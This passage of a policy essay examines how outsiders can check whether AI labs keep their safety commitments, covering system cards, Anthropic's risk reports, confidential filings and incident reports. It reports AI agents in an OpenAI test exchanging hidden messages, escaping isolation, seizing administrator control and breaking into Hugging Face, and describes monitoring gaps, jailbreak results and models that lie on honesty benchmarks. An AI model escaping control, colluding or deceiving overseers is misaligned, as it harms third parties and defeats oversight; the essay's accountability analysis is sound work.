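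The row on misalignment led to a public dispute. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and one that is also good at hacking might disable the controls around it. The framework therefore requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when a lab widely uses a High cybersecurity model internally. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed actions only after a model had taken them, so it couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it must justify its protections.

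That would be close to an admission that OpenAI had not kept its promise, except that the company added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in later versions. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

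### Did the promise depend on autonomy?

The watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by failing to put the misalignment safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote that the language "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

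OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework's table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the risk column, the danger of a model evading OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguard column is headed "guidelines", and under another part of the framework, OpenAI is supposed to work out how harm could plausibly happen before it selects protections. If a model can't act alone for long, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need the protections meant for a model that can.

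However, the requirement itself has no such condition. It is explicitly limited to "large-scale internal deployment", so its drafters could have added another limit if they had intended one. OpenAI's reading would also make the line nearly redundant, because another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report on a model with long-range autonomy that reaches High in any category.

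An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's position even harder to defend. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient. One is that the model lacks autonomous ability, and the suggested evidence is an evaluation of long-range autonomy. The list is only illustrative, but it treats a lack of autonomy as something OpenAI would have to demonstrate to satisfy the requirement, not as a reason to skip it. OpenAI wrote in the card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, so it couldn't properly demonstrate that the model lacked autonomy.

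OpenAI also used opposite burdens of proof in the same card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards.

The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular ran. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before, with a score of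 0.88 out of 1. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy was. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and it had instructed the model to commit the sabotage.

An outsider can't tell from this whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but doesn't need to know. The critics read the text better, and even if autonomy matters, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked it and had no good way to do so. This is a case of a narrowed reading. The Midas Project is right that OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release, rather than in the system card that depended on the clarification.

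OpenAI repeated this argument in its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It added that it had observed GPT-5.3-Codex in use inside the company, and that the model had shown limited ability to stay coherent and keep to a goal. Direct observation is better evidence than a proxy test, but outsiders have only the company's one-sentence summary of it.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the founder of the Midas Project, who argues that a model able to do this "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asks where the safeguards are now. The attack doesn't prove that the February model had the same ability, since the models involved were newer. But it shows that within six months OpenAI had models that, by its own reading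 of the rule, were not exempt from the safeguards. It had spent those months treating the safeguards as future work.

### What California has done

The disputed promise may not have been legally binding, because OpenAI has more than one framework and SB 53 may cover only one of them. Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, while her July article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The attorney general would first have to establish which document OpenAI had put forward to comply with SB 53 on 5 February.

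At the start of the card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but it didn't explain until near the end that it had left one out, and why. Someone who read only the introduction would get the wrong impression. If accused of misleading the public, however, OpenAI could invoke the statute's good-faith exception and point out that it had disclosed its interpretation in the same document.

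In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its first public steps against OpenAI came after the Hugging Face attack. In late September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

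California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control while the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

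The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can base an unfair competition claim on a violation of another statute. But the suit centres on the July attack, so the court may never decide whether a lab can read a new condition into its framework on the day it releases a model. An outsider who found the gap in February had a strong case on paper, but the state acted publicly only after a company was attacked.

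### A late card, an untested update and a 50 percent limit

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than the existing state of the art, and made similar promises to the G7 that year and in Seoul in 2024. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) report that a spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later, but Google published the card later in April.

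On 9 April an outsider would have marked the promise "unmet", and by the end of the month "met, but late". The White House promise had no deadline, so Google could have kept saying indefinitely that a missing report was on its way. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the release. California's SB 53 now requires the labs it covers to publish the report before or at the same time as the release. In Seoul, Google had also promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, but it would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, so that item was "not shown" regardless of when the card came out.

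An update to an existing model raises a different problem, because the lab can argue that it has already done the tests. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. According to the Midas Project's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

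When the Midas Project asked about this, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

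Google's first answer, even if true, doesn't meet the promise, because better performance triggers a new evaluation whichever model produces it. Some of the jump may come from the extra reasoning time, since the comparison is with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro, but users still got the improved performance. Google's second answer could mean that it kept the promise, so the right mark is "not shown". Only the timing supports the suspicion about the hidden model. Google could have settled the matter by publishing the extra evaluations with their dates.

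xAI made the easiest promise to check. In the framework it published in August 2025, it set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure and measures how often it says things it doesn't believe. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. The Information reported the violation after the watchdog AI Lab Watch had noticed it in the company's own documents.

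xAI's explanation was that Grok Code Fast 1 was a coding model, so the limit did not apply. That is a second narrowed reading, and a weaker one than OpenAI's. A coding model acts on files and systems, often without anyone watching each step, so dishonesty could do more damage there than in a chat. Unless the framework exempted coding models, the mark is "unmet".

Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49 percent, so xAI kept its promise by one percentage point. (Gallagher calls this score an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, so it must be the share of lies.) If xAI used 1,000 questions, chance could move the result by about three points in either direction, so a second run might have put the model over the limit. A lab could also run the test several times and report only the best result. To rule that out, xAI would have to say how many times it ran the test and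 publish every score.

The limit is a precise number, which makes it easy to check, but it is also very lenient. It allows a lab to release a model that lies half the time on MASK. Such a model will lie less in ordinary use, because MASK tries to provoke lies, but the commitment is still weak.

### How a complete card can hide drift

An outsider could mark every item "met" and still miss a lab's drift, because the lab made most of the choices behind the results. The most important choice is often whether the model reached a threshold. OpenAI's framework says these decisions reflect "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. A group of internal experts reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. If OpenAI grew slightly more willing each year to decide that a model fell short of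 a threshold, no single system card would reveal the change.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. OpenAI must halt development of any model that is Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan that the models in the July attack seemed to qualify. The Midas Project's founder agreed, but admitted that "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold.

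Tests also change from one model to the next, often for good reasons. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added four scenarios to its set of simulated network attacks, which made 15 in total. The card's results allow a comparison with and without the new ones:

| Share of scenarios passed | All 15 | The 11 older ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 91% |

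On the full set, GPT-5.3-Codex leads GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20 points, but on the older scenarios it leads by only 9. Both comparisons are fair, since the new scenarios were harder and tested different skills, but OpenAI's headline figure reflects only one comparison. OpenAI also gave another older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, a score of 47 percent, or seven passes out of 15, although the card has no results for it on the four new scenarios. On the 11 scenarios with results, it passed 64 percent.

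These changes made the new model look more dangerous, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI was hiding the model's abilities. But a lab that wanted a model to look safer could replace scenarios its models pass with ones they fail.

Gaps in the data cause similar trouble. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in its web application test because of technical difficulties, and similar problems led it to leave GPT-5.3-Codex out of a comparison in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card. The people who attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's misuse monitor worked with earlier models instead. OpenAI disclosed all of this and thought that using earlier models was unlikely to matter much. Each gap is minor, but a reader who wants to follow one measurement across several cards will often find data missing.

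Finally, readers get tired when checking long documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, by the independent researcher Samadi (2026), compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found them most useful where a reader could trace a test result to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Length did not guarantee this. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models runs to 124 pages, and Samadi praises it for explaining how uncertainty about a threshold led the company to apply stronger protections. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is short, but the evidence behind its main safety claim is in a separate report, so a reader needs both documents to check the claim.

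Long cards also contain mistakes that few people will catch. In the results table of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, GPT-5.2-Codex is the only model that solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but in the text below the table, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This mistake is minor, but a similar one in a sentence about safeguards would be serious.

### Products with no card of their own

Many AI products never get a card that an outsider could check. The AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other universities, examined 30 leading AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. It used public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the results:

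- Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no data from outside testing for 23.
- Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations for only four of those.
- Safety information was missing most often for agents that browse the web (64 percent of the relevant fields) and for business agents (63 percent). For chat agents the figure was 43 percent.

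Across all topics, the researchers found no information for only 198 of 1,350 fields, or about 15 percent. Developers were far more likely to describe what their agents could do than how they had tested them for danger.

Most of these agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that does have a card. But Leon Staufer, who led the study, notes that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules its developer gives it. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe when given a password and a web browser. The missing information isn't evidence of drift, since many of these developers never promised to publish it.

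### Bad news in a card

Labs sometimes publish results that make them look worse. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid specialists to spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a safeguard on a range of dangerous requests. They submitted 21, of which six worked completely and 14 in part. Other testers reported 132 confirmed cases in which the misuse monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI published all these figures and released the model anyway, on the grounds that it had other layers of protection and would fix the flaws.

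Google likewise disclosed in October 2026 that it had accidentally penalised a model during a training run for what the model wrote in its reasoning. People outside the company probably could not have discovered this.

Such admissions make the rest of a card more believable, since a lab that only wanted to look good would have left them out. They don't excuse a broken promise, but watchdogs should use them carefully. The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI mainly because OpenAI had written that its monitoring was inadequate and its wording ambiguous. If labs learn that they are accused whenever they admit a problem but never when they stay silent, they will admit less. To prevent this, watchdogs should make a lab's omissions as visible as its admissions.

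### Would a better format help?

A table of commitments at the front of every card would do that. It would have one row for each promise in the framework, with the exact wording, whether the model triggered it, what the lab did, and the page with the evidence. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to fill in the row for misalignment safeguards or leave a conspicuous blank. If it had written "Not triggered, because we read this rule as requiring long-range autonomy," readers would have learned on the first page what they instead learned from a note near the end.

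The lab would still fill in the table itself, and it could write "met" where an outsider would disagree. But "met" next to an exact promise could turn out to be false, and in California a materially false statement could lead to a lawsuit. The lab already has to do this analysis internally, so filling in the table should take little extra work.

Reporting standards address a different weakness, the quality of the evidence behind each row. Under STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 that begins with chemical and biological tests, labs would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Samadi describes draft guidance in which NIST, the US standards agency, makes similar requests for benchmarks in general and asks labs to qualify their claims. If xAI had followed standards like these, readers would have seen that Grok 4.1 Thinking's one-point margin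 was fragile. The standards could also require labs to report results on old and new test questions separately, so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

They would have helped much less with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI described its tests and their limits quite thoroughly in that model's system card. The dispute was over what the company had promised to do with the results. For a reader looking for drift, the table of commitments should come first.

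Gallagher doubts that better reporting is enough while labs write the rules they report against. She would prefer something like financial accounting, where an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. She also gives the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing what a framework must contain, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know the best rules. A required format would be compatible with both positions, because it would make a lab account for each promise where readers can find it without dictating what the lab promises.

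A system card doesn't cover a model that the lab hasn't released, whatever the card's format. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and more capable than anything OpenAI was selling, so a check of release documents would have started too late to catch it.

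## Periodic risk reports and unreleased models

Because a periodic risk report isn't tied to a launch, it can cover models that never get a system card and describe what went wrong between releases. Readers can also compare its assessment of each risk with the previous report's. Anthropic promised such reports when it dropped its pause commitment. Its second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July.

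### The models Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic revealed in August that it had two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was stronger, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff "heavily used" it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use.

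The best measure of the difference comes from CoBench, a test built from internal problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. A model passes an item if it finds the root cause. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead. Someone who read only the company's system cards would have known neither figure, nor how much of its engineering already relied on an unreleased model.

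Before staff could use Model 2 widely, Anthropic reviewed the risks and tried the model first in parts of the company with better controls. The review was much shorter than one before a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model. That is a weak check for a model that would soon do much of the company's engineering, but readers can use it as a baseline. If the next unreleased model is far more capable and gets the same short review, they can point out that the review did not become more thorough as capabilities grew.

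Anthropic also described how it monitors its staff's use of AI. One AI monitor checks the output of most internal users. A second checks a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might take an action with serious effects. Other software filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic acknowledged that the system misses some uses and that there are simple ways to switch it off.

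The figure of 50 cases a week is one of the few published numbers that could reveal a resource shortfall. If internal use grew tenfold by the next report and researchers still read 50 cases a week, Anthropic would have to show that its filtering had improved enough to compensate for the growth.

### Eleven months without the weapons filters

The most serious disclosure in the August report concerns a failure of the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

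The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the filters and the logging, so dangerous exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for, and thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

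Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, which left 62. That number is reassuringly small, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 detects disguised dangerous questions.

This was a breach, even if it was an accident. The policy in force for most of the period let Anthropic give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equal assurance. For the contractors, the vetting was often poor and the monitoring was off.

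Anthropic could not have disclosed the gap in a system card while it was unaware of it. A card could have accurately reported how well the filters worked for customers without mentioning contractors. The February risk report failed for the same reason. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low", and in August it revised that February rating to "low". Anthropic would have given the original rating whether the filters were on or off, so the rating provided no evidence about the filters (a likelihood ratio of 1).

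The gap closed in April, but the public didn't learn of it until mid-August. Reports that come out every three to six months make such a delay normal. A lab that finds a lapse this large shouldn't wait for the next scheduled report to disclose it.

### When a verdict changes

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might sabotage research or escape the company's control. It moved the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent security incidents involving its models. It still thought its detailed arguments probably supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

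A higher risk rating isn't drift, and like the admissions in a system card, it makes the rest of the report somewhat more believable. But "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions, so it is hard to know how much the risk had grown. Mowshowitz read the same evidence and was inclined to call the risk "medium". A lab could make its ratings comparable by attaching a range of probabilities to each, or by saying what it would do differently when a rating rises.

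For automated AI research, the rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had done so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Someone who compared only the two ratings would have missed this drop in confidence.

The report's list of policy changes helps to settle whether version 3.3 weakened the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic's short notes left unclear. Mowshowitz reads the new text as covering only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He thinks that is a reasonable main worry but objects that the text leaves out other ways a model might help someone make a weapon, and for those the new threshold is weaker.

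### What the public version left out

Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed, and gives its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what it may redact. It removed an entire appendix from the February report but left its place marked in the table of contents. According to Webull, the policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions.

Readers can allow for a marked omission more easily than for a public sentence that is more confident than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic wrote about the doubling test for AI research in the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that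 estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right. Readers needed to know how close Anthropic was to a threshold that would trigger new duties, and they couldn't learn that from the public sentence, because a factor of 1.2 would also have been "not yet" two. The sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, though, and Anthropic did tell the public that its confidence had fallen. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement would have surprised readers of the private report much less than readers of the public one.

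Anthropic also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by printing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing even though they still can't check the reasoning.

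### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the selection and can also request a review itself. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. It had not requested a review of the August report when the report came out, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time. The policy also lets Anthropic divide an unredacted review among several outsiders, in which case perhaps none of them would see everything.

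METR has reviewed several of the reports anyway, on widely varying terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it considered for the February section on automated research. Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

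METR had followed the same procedure in March, when it reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews lets outsiders see which arguments Anthropic changed after someone challenged them. Because a risk report can change after publication, outsiders should save a copy of each version, as they would for a framework.

The October review of the misalignment section was much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

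The right to veto still weakens the evidence, though METR at least disclosed it.

For the November review of automated research, METR had the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR questioned Anthropic's view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

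The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude raised some of the same doubts as outside critics, including whether Anthropic's tests for misalignment can be trusted when the company knows in advance what it will measure. The review may help Anthropic find mistakes, but it is not an independent check.

### The five questions

Anthropic's report does well on comparison over time because the company repeats the exercise, corrects an old rating when it was wrong, and lists its policy changes. The company has also committed to fixed timing, with the next report due by mid-February 2027. An outsider could tell whether it missed that deadline without any technical knowledge.

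Many of its statements could also be disproved if they were false. For example, a former contractor or a vendor's records could contradict the figure of 50,000 people with access to the unfiltered models. "Low risk" is much harder to disprove, because readers should expect a year without a catastrophe whether the risk is low or moderate.

The report's greatest weakness is that the lab controls what bad news comes out, because it decides what to look for. Anthropic did not count cyberattacks among its core dangers because it did not consider them catastrophic enough on their own, yet security incidents led it to raise the misalignment rating. In some of these incidents, its models had reached the internet during tests that should have been closed off from it. The company found out only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

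That search shows how a lab can miss a problem without hiding anything. If nobody looks at the logs, the lab has nothing to disclose, and its report looks the same as that of a lab with no problem. Outsiders should therefore look at how each problem was found. A lab whose routine checks find most of its failures deserves more trust than one that learns of them by luck or because a rival had a similar problem.

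The report can also arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Readers learned about Model 2 a month after the reporting period ended, when staff were already using it heavily. A customer or regulator who objected could hope to influence only the next model.

### Comparing labs

Anthropic publishes these reports under its own policy, which it could rewrite to stop publishing them. None of the three American state laws requires a lab to publish a regular assessment of the risk from all its models. The yearly audits in Illinois will come closest.

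The best way to compare labs is for one outside body to ask all of them the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt. This pilot covered the month from 16 February and examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

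The pilot measured danger and did not check whether each lab had kept its promises, so an outsider who wants to detect drift would still have to compare its findings with each lab's framework. But if METR repeated the exercise with the same questions, which no single lab had chosen, readers could see whether the labs' controls were keeping up with their models.

### California's confidential summaries

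According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Instead, large labs send confidential summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

The public therefore can't use the summaries to detect drift. A lab that doubled its internal use of a dangerous model and cut its monitoring in half would look the same from outside as one that did neither.

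Officials are in a better position, but they also depend on what the labs write. A summary covers only the assessment the lab carried out, however limited. The office can check the summaries against the lab's incident reports. The text of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each report of a critical safety incident to include whether the incident was associated with internal use. If a lab's summaries describe tight controls and its incident reports describe models escaping from them, an official with access to both can ask the lab to explain the discrepancy.

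California could make the system more useful to the public, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing each lab's chosen schedule and the date of each submission. Outsiders would then see if a lab went from filing every three months to once a year just as its internal use was growing, or stopped filing on time.

### Secrecy and candour

The best argument for confidentiality is that disclosing some facts about safeguards makes them easier to defeat. Anthropic asked several models, including Model 2, to guess the most important weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and the models did not name the ones the company was most worried about. If Anthropic published a precise list, attackers could read it, and future models might learn it from their training data.

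Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive information about computing power and training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators deep access instead of full publication, and letting them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Commercial secrecy can also serve safety if disclosure would help a less careful rival move faster. But a lab will be tempted to describe embarrassing facts as commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has done so.

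People may also write more honestly when they don't expect the public to read every word. Anthropic, for example, was more open about its uncertainty in the private version of the August report than in the public one. That candour helps the public only if someone passes it on, and without METR, readers would have had only the more confident version.

These arguments justify much less secrecy than a lab might like. A lab has a strong case for keeping a security flaw secret while the flaw is open, but a much weaker one after fixing it, as Anthropic had done with the contractor filters. The case for keeping a lab's overall judgement secret is also weak. The public learns a lot from a sentence such as "our best estimate is just under two, and we may be above it", and a rival gains very little.

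Anthropic tried a sensible way to settle such cases in its first risk report, the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). The report allowed text to be removed if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A lab that did this for every report, and published the reviewers' objections, would find it harder to use secrecy to protect its reputation.

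## Incident reports

A lab plans its risk reports months ahead, but it can't choose when an accident happens. An accident may expose a gap that nobody at the lab was looking for, and a victim or a journalist may find the gap first. But an accident alone is weak evidence of drift, because a lab can have one even while keeping all its commitments.

### From an incident to a broken promise

An outsider can learn more by naming the commitment that should have prevented or caught the event, and then deciding which of three descriptions fits it.

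- *Absent*: no commitment covered the activity. This counts as drift (uncovered activity) only if the activity grew after the lab made its promises.
- *Unmet*: the commitment applied and the lab didn't do what it had said. This is a breach.
- *Insufficient*: the lab did what it had promised and the event happened anyway. The lab has not drifted, but it needs a stronger rule.

Suppose a model deletes a customer's files during an internal test. If the lab had promised to test only on copies but used the originals, the commitment was unmet. If it used copies and the model reached the originals anyway, the commitment was insufficient. If the lab had said nothing about customer data in tests, the commitment was absent. The customer loses the same files in all three cases, so an outsider reading a report that describes only the damage can't tell which case it was.

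### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, running them as thousands of separate agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part.

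Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying 37-page technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file. Others soon start to exchange messages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
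| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
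| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds two updates, and Hugging Face publishes a detailed post-mortem |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board at a security conference |
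| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish an outside assessment |

In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack unprecedented and described the test environment as "highly isolated", but did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. A reader with only the notice would have judged the isolation insufficient but seen no sign of drift. The information that pointed to drift came out over the next five weeks.

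The alarm of 27 June appears in OpenAI's technical report but not among the 16 entries in the timeline in its blog post, so it was easy to miss. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have", which is a much weaker admission.

OpenAI had little choice about issuing the first notice. Hugging Face had told it on 20 July that the address of an OpenAI system had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the matter quiet for long. Outsiders had almost no way to discover the June alarm, so OpenAI's decision to publish it is better evidence of candour than the first notice.

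### Which commitment failed?

The commitment most relevant to the attack concerned monitoring. OpenAI already used AI monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. In August, OpenAI disclosed that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had also switched off the filters that stop its models from hacking, which made sense because it wanted to measure how well they could hack. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, because monitoring a model doesn't lower its score.

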